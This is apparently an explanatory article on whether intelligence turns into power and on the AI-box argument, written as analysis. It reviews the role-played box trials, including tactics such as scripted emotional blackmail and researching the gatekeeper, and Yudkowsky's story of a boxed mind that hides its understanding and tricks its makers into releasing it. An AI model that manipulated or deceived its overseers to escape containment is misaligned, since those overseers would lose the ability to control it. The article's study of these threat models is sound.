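# How real-world power scales with intelligence, and what the AI-box argument assumes

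## What intelligence, agency, power and an AI box are

The AI-box argument is a thought experiment about whether people could contain a machine far more intelligent than they are. The machine runs on a sealed computer whose only link to the outside is a text screen, and a person guards it. The argument is that the machine would get out anyway, most likely by persuading the guard to release it, and would then take control of events in the world. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from AI systems, have discussed versions of the argument since the 1990s.

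The AI-box argument depends on a more general belief that a more intelligent system can, for that reason alone, gain more influence and more control over physical events. Critics answer that plenty of clever people have no influence, and that some experiments take years however clever the experimenter is. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words for different things.

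### The basic terms

An early and still common definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making wise judgements and having original ideas in science. A system that met this definition would therefore be a better persuader than any human, though not necessarily one who could persuade everyone. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where a superintelligence is a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

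None of this implies unlimited ability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offers the comparison of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot, though a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. His definition in *Superintelligent* (2016) requires only that no human could think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it chooses, and even the best available plan can fail.

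Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions over time. A system can have great cognitive skill and very little agency, as when a language model answers one question and stops. Developers can add agency through software that surrounds the model. In the usual design, which Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a person states an objective, the model writes a plan, and the software carries out the steps and returns the results so the model can revise the plan.

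Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including outcomes that others resist. The philosopher Tarsney defines it more exactly by treating an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy the agent could follow produces a "lottery", a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and some others too. For example, a passport gives a traveller more power because they can still stay at home but can also go abroad. On this account, an agent's power does not depend on what it wants.

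An AI box is an arrangement that cuts an AI system off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the system and can release it. The box restricts what the system can do, since it can act only by sending messages, and what it can learn, since it sees only what people show it.

### Intelligence as goal achievement

The word "intelligence" has two senses in this debate. One is success at reaching goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, arrived at this sense by collecting psychologists' definitions and looking for what they had in common, and then turned it into a formula:

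$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that signals how well the agent is doing.
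- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect, on average, in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
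- $\sum$ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the result: the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps guessing 1 is right in only 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to 2 is right in 81%. Because the formula sums over environments of both kinds, it gives a higher score to a player who learns.

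Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, scores very low. Its expected reward in chess is excellent, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer $\Upsilon$ as a definition and leave a practical test for later. Legg and Veness (2011) attempt one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that building it is not straightforward.

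### Intelligence as cognitive skill

The other sense, which is closer to everyday use, is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, whatever it achieves in the world. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" and lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning among its parts. They consider this compatible with their own definition because they see intelligence as the effect of such capacities. But people who argue over intelligence and power disagree about how large an effect a given capacity has, and in which circumstances.

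Whether "more intelligence means more power" can be tested depends on what intelligence means. Suppose Ruth and Tom both run for mayor. Ruth does better on every reasoning test, but Tom grew up in the town, knows half the voters, and wins, as he does at most things he attempts. If intelligence means goal achievement, Tom is the more intelligent of the two, and the election could not have refuted the claim. If it means cognitive skill, Ruth is more intelligent but Tom has the power. The claim is then empirical and fails in this case, and we would need to count many such cases to learn how often it holds.

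Arguments go wrong when they switch from one sense of "intelligence" to the other. For example, someone might show that a machine will have superhuman cognitive skill, say by pointing to the theorems it proves, and then assume it will have the power that comes with superhuman goal achievement. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). The word "power" can cause a similar problem. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow's observation that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, then it is useful by definition, and claiming that it is useful becomes uninteresting.

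Even for goal achievement, the slogan is only nearly true by definition. $\Upsilon$ is an average over all describable environments, and the human world is just one of them, with a very long description. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight smaller than one in $10^{300}$. An agent could therefore have a very high score and still do badly in the human world, just as Deep Blue has a low score and plays superb chess. Luck also affects whether an agent achieves its goals. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "Yes", but who will shoot the player for saying "Yes" in the thirteenth round. The intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" by then and dies, while a player who never spotted the pattern may survive. Intelligence in their sense concerns what is likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

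### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Calling something "a thousand times smarter than us" assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. There is some support for such a scale in humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this correlation in a number called the g-factor. Many of them now place g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. They also distinguish fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated.

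The correlation between abilities holds for humans but isn't guaranteed for machines. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. IQ scores don't help either, because they rank a person relative to a group of other people, which is why Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. Their formula produces a single number by fixing how much weight each environment gets. With different weights, two agents could change places in the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions but rejects their reason for giving simple environments more weight.

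In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that intelligence, at least as a comparison between species, is not well defined, let alone measurable in one dimension, and that people worried about AI should ask about power, "the ability to modify one's environment". In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that it is not, and that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power. But they add that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far surpassed chimpanzees.

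That reply seems right, since a large gap can exist without a single scale to measure it. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

### Three shapes for the returns to intelligence

If cognitive skill can be measured on a scale, the returns to intelligence are how much more a system achieves for each gain in skill. These returns could follow at least three patterns.

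Returns may be steady. A bookkeeper who works 10% faster gets through 10% more accounts in a day, and getting another 10% faster brings a similar gain.

Returns to intelligence may diminish. In tic-tac-toe, a child who learns to block the opponent's line loses less often, but an adult who has worked out the whole game cannot improve further. Yudkowsky notes that even a superintelligence could not beat a human who plays it correctly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of agents that improve themselves by running experiments. Raising intelligence from the setting that stood for superintelligence to the maximum made agents only 1.02 to 1.12 times faster at finding all the improvements there were. Even at the maximum, an agent needed 902 units of time when the experiments were physical, against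 9.4 when they were digital. The designers chose how long each experiment took, so the results show how a fixed wait comes to take up most of the time once thinking is fast, but not how slow real experiments must be.

Returns to intelligence may instead stay flat until a threshold, then jump. A single mark on the bar exam can decide whether a law graduate may practise. A gatekeeper's decision is similar, since the box either opens or stays shut. If a threshold exists, the failures of weaker systems are little evidence of what a stronger one could do. This also makes the idea easy to abuse, because a believer can always claim that the threshold lies just beyond the latest failure.

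People who disagree about which pattern applies often disagree about what actions are open to the system. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence can only draw at tic-tac-toe if it plays within the rules, but in a real match that it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the other player. The rules limit how well a player can do, so a player who can act outside them faces a different limit.

It is also uncertain how an AI's skill grows with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Skill would then rise by one step a year if each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the last, but it would grow tenfold a year if skill is proportional to compute. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

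### The box argument as three claims

The AI-box argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

The inference claim is that a superintelligence could learn what it needs about the world from very little data. For this to be true, the data must contain enough information to rule out the wrong answers, and the system must have enough computing power to extract it. Legg and Hutter give an example of how data can fall short. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, where $k$ is the position in the sequence, produces the same four numbers and then 58. People choose 10 because they prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. A fifth observation would show which answer is right, but a system in a box may have no way to get one. The inference claim therefore depends on how well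 a preference for simplicity can make up for missing observations.

The escape claim is that a boxed superintelligence would get out, typically by persuading its gatekeeper. For this to work, the gatekeeper must have the means to release the system, and there must be some message, within the time and text allowed, that would persuade them to do it. Alternatively, the system could exploit a flaw in the box itself. That route has become less speculative. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system of the kind that let a program with limited rights take full control of its machine.

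The takeover claim is that a superintelligence with access to the world could turn its intelligence into decisive control, or what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. For this to be true, returns to intelligence must not level off too early. A bottleneck is anything other than intelligence that limits what the system can achieve, such as materials, time or other people's permission, and the system must get past each one before its opponents can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a superintelligence could do this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

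If one claim is false, the others may still be true. The inference claim would matter little for a system that had already learned from a large library of human writing, and a system whose owner connects it to the internet would not have to escape.

### Being able to gain power and wanting to

All three claims are about ability, and a system might have the ability without the motive to use it, or the motive without the ability. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence has no intrinsic connection with final goals, the things an agent values for their own sake. If the thesis is right, high intelligence guarantees neither benevolence nor a desire to dominate.

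Arguments from ability to motive usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as survival or resources, serve almost any final goal. Tarsney tests this for power by considering an agent that reliably chooses what best serves its goals, which are drawn at random with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers all the lotteries over outcomes that another does and some more, it gives the agent more power, and the agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra options extend in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly might, the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

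Real choices are seldom like this, because most open some options and close others. Often neither of the resulting positions counts as more powerful, and the theorem then predicts nothing. Tarsney finds the prediction more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so the case for expecting the motive depends partly on how much power the agent could realistically gain.

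## The AI-box thought experiment and its role-played trials, from 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early version of the escape claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected superhuman machines but thought people could confine them with built-in rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

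To argue against physical barriers, Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner. You cannot leave your house, and you can exchange only limited data with your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds outside, and a two-hour conversation gives the prisoner about 228 years to think. If a master takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost four months for it. Speed therefore gives the prisoner far more time to prepare each message, but no more information about the masters than a slow thinker would get from the same exchange.

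Vinge's prisoner only needs to think faster than its keepers. He called a mind that is human in quality but faster "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond speed. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He also argued against built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the dangerous models.

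In Vinge's story, the prisoner can escape without anyone deciding to release it. Its masters follow its advice because the advice is useful, and don't notice that it also helps the prisoner escape. They could remove this risk only by ignoring everything the prisoner tells them, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

### Yudkowsky's bet

The role-played trials grew out of a narrower dispute about whether a machine could persuade a person to knowingly release it. Yudkowsky (2002) set out the dispute in *AI-Box Experiments* as a dialogue on the SL4 mailing list on 6 July 2002. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would persuade them to let it out, because "humans are not secure". When the first speaker insists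 that a person can always say no, the second offers to test this in an experiment.

Yudkowsky had by then run it twice. He played the AI and a doubter played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he liked, and Yudkowsky would pay him if he held out. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let the AI out. McFadzean knew that Russell had let it out but did not regard that as proof. According to Yudkowsky (2008) in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, McFadzean thought seriously before answering that he could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get released.

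Both sides agreed never to reveal what happened in the chat, only who won.

### The rules and whom they favour

The games with Russell and McFadzean had only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards as a guide for later players, and it added most of the gatekeeper's written duties. He says he had already followed the restrictions on the AI player voluntarily, but wishes he had specified the gatekeeper's duties earlier.

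Several rules help the AI player:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time. Turning away to listen to music for two hours is a breach.
- The AI player cannot lose before the time is up except by conceding, and may continue afterwards if the gatekeeper is willing to talk. The gatekeeper cannot announce that any plea for freedom will lead to the destruction of the hardware.
- The gatekeeper cannot disengage by demanding something nobody can simulate. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and both treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.
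- The AI player dictates the result of every test. When the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code or tries the cancer cure on patients, the AI player decides what the inspection or the trial finds. The AI player may also decide how the AI was built.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and has the right, as well as the power, to open the box. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or insist on a committee.
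- The AI player may lie and manipulate without regard to the usual ethics of persuasion. Even a telephone call outside the game, promising that the AI is honest, may be a tactic.

Other rules help the gatekeeper:

- The AI player may offer or threaten nothing in the real world. The character can promise the moon, but the person playing it cannot offer $100 or hire thugs.
- The release must be a voluntary decision. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count.
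- Smuggled designs do not count either. The gatekeeper might accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or grant a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, and the AI player would still not have won.
- The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. No invention or backstory obliges the gatekeeper to care.
- The gatekeeper has the final word in any dispute about the rules.

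The AI player thus decides what is true in the imaginary world, but only the gatekeeper can decide whether the AI is released. Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, objected that the AI player's first lie might be agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends a message admitting the release. He argued that the AI player cannot break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting that consent "shows something in itself".

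The rule on smuggled designs excludes the escape that Vinge described. A gatekeeper who follows helpful advice and so frees the machine by accident still wins the game. Yudkowsky chose this rule because he wanted to test a stronger claim, that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through text alone. He suggested variants for other people to try, including one with a committee of gatekeepers and one in which a judge decides whether a gift was a Trojan horse.

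### The record

After 2002 people began offering Yudkowsky large sums, in one case $5,000, to try the experiment on them. The stakes were now reversed, with the gatekeeper paying if the AI got out. He writes that these challengers did not seem sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them and were just curious, but that the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

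He has disclosed only that his method involved no "super-clever special trick" and that he did it "the hard way". He also dismissed two popular guesses, that he had threatened to destroy the world once he got out and that he had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. A gatekeeper would probably keep refusing in either case.

The largest series is Justin Corwin's, with 26 trials. *AI boxing*, a page on the wiki of the online reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, reports that Corwin got out in many of them but not all, and gives no count. A reader commenting on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* recalled what seems to be the same series. The reader said everyone released the AI except one woman, a fundamentalist Christian, who considered AI research immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. That would make 25 releases in 26 trials, but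 the reader called the memory "extremely fallible", so the figure is too unreliable to use. Corwin also played under easier conditions than Yudkowsky. He set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had volunteered.

Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, lost as the AI in January 2013 and reported two wins that September, one by escaping as the AI and the other as gatekeeper. In the gatekeeper game, Tuxedage persuaded the AI player, Fjoelsvider, to concede after 80 minutes and stay in the box.

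Tuxedage's escape came against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and answer each message and could not browse other websites during the game. Beforehand, Tuxedage studied SoundLogic's personality and moral views, partly from second-hand information, and scripted 30 to 40 tactics, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. At most seven or eight would fit into the time. Tuxedage planned to present arguments too quickly for SoundLogic to consider any of them carefully. Tuxedage made a mistake by improvising halfway through, but still escaped without using the tactics held in reserve.

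When someone asked in the comments whether he stood by his decision, SoundLogic replied after some thought that he did not. He described it as a "let the AI out of the box phase" that had lasted quite a while, but if the AI had been real, his later regret would not have mattered.

Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bids for further games, to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes the games, which ran to 13,000 words against Alexei and 17,000 against an anonymous gatekeeper. The original rule let the AI player invent facts. Alexei worried that this made winning too easy, so the players let the gatekeeper decide what was true in the imaginary world instead. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it spent in the box, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody died. He still came close to losing a couple of times,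 and believes he would have lost under the original rule. The anonymous gatekeeper had read the earlier reports, knew that Tuxedage relied on scripts, and used deception to disrupt them.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
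| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three challengers | Offers in the thousands, payable on release | One released, two did not |
| By 2013 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | – | Many released, not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | – | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more on release | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | Not released |
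| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 on release | Not released |

Tuxedage escaped once in four attempts in these games. Tuxedage's own tally of three wins and three losses looks better because it includes the win as gatekeeper and another win that neither September report describes.

Other players have published accounts of single games. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out. Two accounts come from AI players who failed. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, the AI player concluded that "phony promises and threats have no power" but that disgust still works. The player therefore threatened to have a program send the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, which the gatekeeper would have to read in full or open the box. The program did not exist, and the gatekeeper did not give in. A real guard could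 have left the room. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* faced a gatekeeper who found the whole game uninteresting.

### What the numbers can support

Yudkowsky won three of his five games. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that would fit such a result reasonably well. One standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, calculates it as

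$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of wins (0.6), $n$ is the number of games (5), and $z$ is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. This comes to $(0.984 \pm 0.576)/1.768$, or roughly 23% to 88%. A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 15% to 95%. Adding Tuxedage's four games makes four wins in nine and a Wilson interval of 19% to 73%, though that mixes two players and at least two sets of rules.

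Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because the formula treats the games as independent, with fixed odds. But the AI player learned from each game, the stakes changed, and Yudkowsky stopped after two losses in a row. The gatekeepers also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them, and Tuxedage played the highest bidders.

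It's hard to tell which way this selection biases the results. People who have publicly declared that nothing could move them should be stubborn, because they have a reputation to protect. But they also enjoy arguments about AI. One commenter on Tuxedage's report wondered whether forum members let the AI out because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously", a weakness that the general population mostly lacks. The reader who remembered Corwin's trials thought his subjects probably came from outside that circle. If so, the trials could help answer this, but only with an exact count and some idea of how hard the subjects tried to refuse.

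Another problem is that nobody knows how many of the AI players' dull defeats went unreported. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that, as far as Tuxedage knew, only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had won as the AI in "many many" experiments, and was then shown one more case. Following the protocol's advice to announce each game and its stake publicly beforehand would solve this, if every player did it.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. It may be enough for his original purpose. His opponents had said that nothing could persuade them, and one genuine release by such a person refutes that claim, whatever the average success rate. It therefore matters whether the releases were genuine.

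### Secrecy

In July 2002, Yudkowsky said he would not publish the transcripts because readers would say that what they read would not have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he argued, they would find it harder to convince themselves that they were safe. He also did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer. Another reason, given in the protocol, is that secrecy spares both players embarrassment, one for trickery and the other for obstinacy.

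The first argument has some merit. If an AI player tailors the attack to one gatekeeper, as Tuxedage did, the transcript may not persuade anyone else, but those readers would be wrong to conclude that no other attack could work on them.

Outsiders cannot tell why the gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who already worries about AI might open the box because a report of a release would make other people take the danger seriously. The protocol forbids the AI player to use such real-world considerations, but only the two players know whether the AI player did. Yudkowsky says that he did not bribe anyone or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment, but other people have to rely on his word and the gatekeepers'.

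Some players have looked for a compromise between secrecy and publication. Tuxedage let Leotal, the gatekeeper from the January game, read the log of the game with SoundLogic, and Leotal confirmed the result and that nobody had broken the rules. Alexei checked the game against the anonymous gatekeeper in the same way. These checks make fabrication less likely, although both checkers were players in the same small community and neither could report which arguments had worked. The cryptographer Hal Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper publicly before the game and suggest reasons for refusing. That would show how firm the gatekeeper was at the start without revealing anything about the attack. The LessWrong Wiki also lists one published log, of a game between MileyCyrus and Dorikka, so secrecy is a custom that players can waive if both agree.

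### Nothing real at stake

Several people who read about the 2002 games could not see why a gatekeeper would lose. Yudkowsky quotes one forum user who pointed out that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages and collect the $10. An obvious explanation is that $10 is very little, and opening an imaginary box harms nobody. In *About the AI box experiment*, a critic argues that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message announcing a release. People may post such a message far more readily than they would release a dangerous machine.

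Participants in *AI box role plays* disagree about whether the lack of real stakes makes a gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade. One argues that a real gatekeeper should be harder to convince than a role-player, because the real gatekeeper's situation matters. Another replies that someone playing to win can ignore every consequence inside the game, while a real gatekeeper might open the box because the consequences of opening it looked better. I. J. Good's "last invention" can really tempt a gatekeeper only if it exists. A real gatekeeper with a dying child would have a reason to listen to an offer of a cure, and a role-player would not. The game therefore removes both the fear that would stop a real gatekeeper from opening the box and the hope that might lead one to open it.

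The results offer a little evidence that gatekeepers are less likely to release the AI when more money is at stake. The AI got out in all three games with $40 or less at stake, against Russell, McFadzean and SoundLogic, but in only one of the five games in which gatekeepers stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars. If stakes made no difference, the four releases among these eight games would include all three low-stakes games about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but the comparison was made after seeing the results, and other things changed along with the money. Tuxedage's last two opponents had read about the methods, and one of them had also taken over the power to dictate facts.

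### A human in the machine's place

No human can play a superintelligence at its full ability. Defenders of the experiment think this makes wins by the person playing the AI more significant. If a person can persuade the gatekeeper to let them out in a few hours of typing, a far better persuader should manage it too, so the human success rate would be a minimum. By the same reasoning, losses are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

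The inference would be sound if the human player had no advantages that the machine lacks, but the human has at least two. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic before the game, while a boxed system knows about its gatekeeper only what its owners or the gatekeeper reveal. One rule also lets the AI player make a cancer cure real by declaring it so, and decide that an inspection of the source code finds nothing alarming. A real system would have to produce a working cure and deceive real inspectors. Alexei believes this rule would have decided his game, which suggests that it matters a good deal. A superintelligence might be able enough to make up for both disadvantages, but then the argument relies on an estimate of its ability, and the human wins no longer set a minimum for what it could do.

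Critics have also questioned whether a large advantage in intelligence gives one mind control over another. The critic in *About the AI box experiment* observes that humans cannot take over a cat's mind, least of all through a terminal that carries only what cats can communicate. A commenter on Tuxedage's report made the same point with a two-year-old who refuses vegetables and stubbornly resists a much cleverer adult. These are fair counterexamples to a general rule, but they are less convincing about gatekeepers, who understand language, follow arguments and sometimes change their minds because of them. The toddler does suggest that stubbornness can protect people better than cleverness does. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent similarly thought that the skills needed to win have little to do with most forms of intelligence, and that people who play to show they cannot be outsmarted are thinking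 about it the wrong way.

Both gatekeepers came away thinking that an AI was more likely to get past them. SoundLogic had given an "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, a 30% chance of doing so. After losing, he raised that to at least 99%. The anonymous gatekeeper went from 50% to more than 80% after winning. These changes show how strongly the experience affected the players, but neither had met such an AI, so their estimates are not independent evidence of what one could do. Tuxedage wrote "I'm not sure what this proves" and noted that these gatekeepers, unlike Yudkowsky's early opponents, had already believed that they could lose to a superhuman AI.

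One of Yudkowsky's points holds despite these doubts. He argued that when people cannot think of an argument that would convince them, this doesn't mean that none exists. Alexei reached the same conclusion, even though he won. He had put Tuxedage's chances at 2% because he could not imagine being persuaded, and afterwards called this "a terrible method" of estimating the risk.

### The part of the escape claim that the trials test

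The protocol assumes that the gatekeeper can open the box, so the trials test only whether a human can persuade a single gatekeeper to do it in a long, unrestricted conversation. If the reports are honest, some people who had firmly resolved to refuse gave way under those conditions. The trials cannot show how often a superintelligence would succeed, and controlled experiments with language models are a better guide to how persuasive actual AI systems are.

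The trials also leave out precautions a careful owner would take. One commenter on the frustrated AI player's report said that the natural response to a plausible argument from a real AI would be to think about it overnight and ask some other smart people. The rules forbid consulting others and let the AI player skip the overnight wait. Nobody in these series tested a box that needed three signatures and a week's delay to open.

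In the other direction, the rules leave out ways of escaping that need no consent, such as software flaws or a night janitor with a mobile phone. Another member of the mailing list, Colin Hales, doubted that the situation would arise, because an AI that understood its jailer well enough to win the argument would never have been confined. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI trained with outside contact and boxed afterwards. He thought a clear demonstration that humans could not keep the AI in would settle all of those proposals at once.

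Vinge's route also remains untested, although one game came close to it. The AI player who found the game frustrating obtained access to the medical databases of the 500 largest American hospitals, continuous video from people's mobile phones, and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won under the protocol because the AI player never got out.

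## How much can be worked out by thought alone: the claim of 2008 and its critics

Everyone who played the AI in the role-played trials already knew what people are like, what a hospital is and how the internet works. A machine whose makers had withheld almost all information would first have to work these things out. The inference claim, whose best-known statement is a short story, is that it could do so from very little data.

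### A message in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world much like ours in which the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes look evenly spaced only from Earth. People record them as a string of binary digits.

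The string's digits fall naturally into groups of 32, neighbouring groups differ in only a few places, and the pattern approximately repeats every 16,384 digits, or about every four and a half hours. Analysts conclude that they are receiving a grid 512 groups wide. The transmission stops after 256 rows, which took seven weeks to arrive and amount to half a megabyte. After years of work, physicists favour two theories. The grid may show objects from a five-dimensional space, projected onto a surface, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. To check that they are not just fitting theories to data they have already seen, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

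Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits objects moving slightly in the five-dimensional space, but not the automaton. After another decade, the third grid shows how those movements are changing and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

Yudkowsky then reveals that humanity is the boxed AI. The grids are frames of video, sent by the slow-witted aliens who made it and are trying to teach it the word for "rock". The humans hide how much they understand and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They read the aliens' physics papers and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. Humanity thinks about 60 billion times faster than its makers, so the decade between two frames lasts about five thousandths of an alien second.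 Vinge's prisoner thinks only a million times faster than its makers.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. Newton's older theory might still rank higher at that point. The machine might guess Einstein's theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. A later LessWrong post, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, gives a milder summary of the claim, in which a huge team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

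*That Alien Message* illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky decided that the message in the story could be decoded. One reader pointed out in the comments that the humans in the story also draw on thousands of years of established science. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection. He thinks mathematicians who had never seen an accelerating ball would still have invented calculus for other purposes, so a mind could have the right equations before it needed them.

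### Counting evidence in bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose there are a billion equally likely hypotheses, and each answer rules out half of those that remain. One answer leaves 500 million, ten leave about a million, and 30 leave only one, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely hypotheses takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

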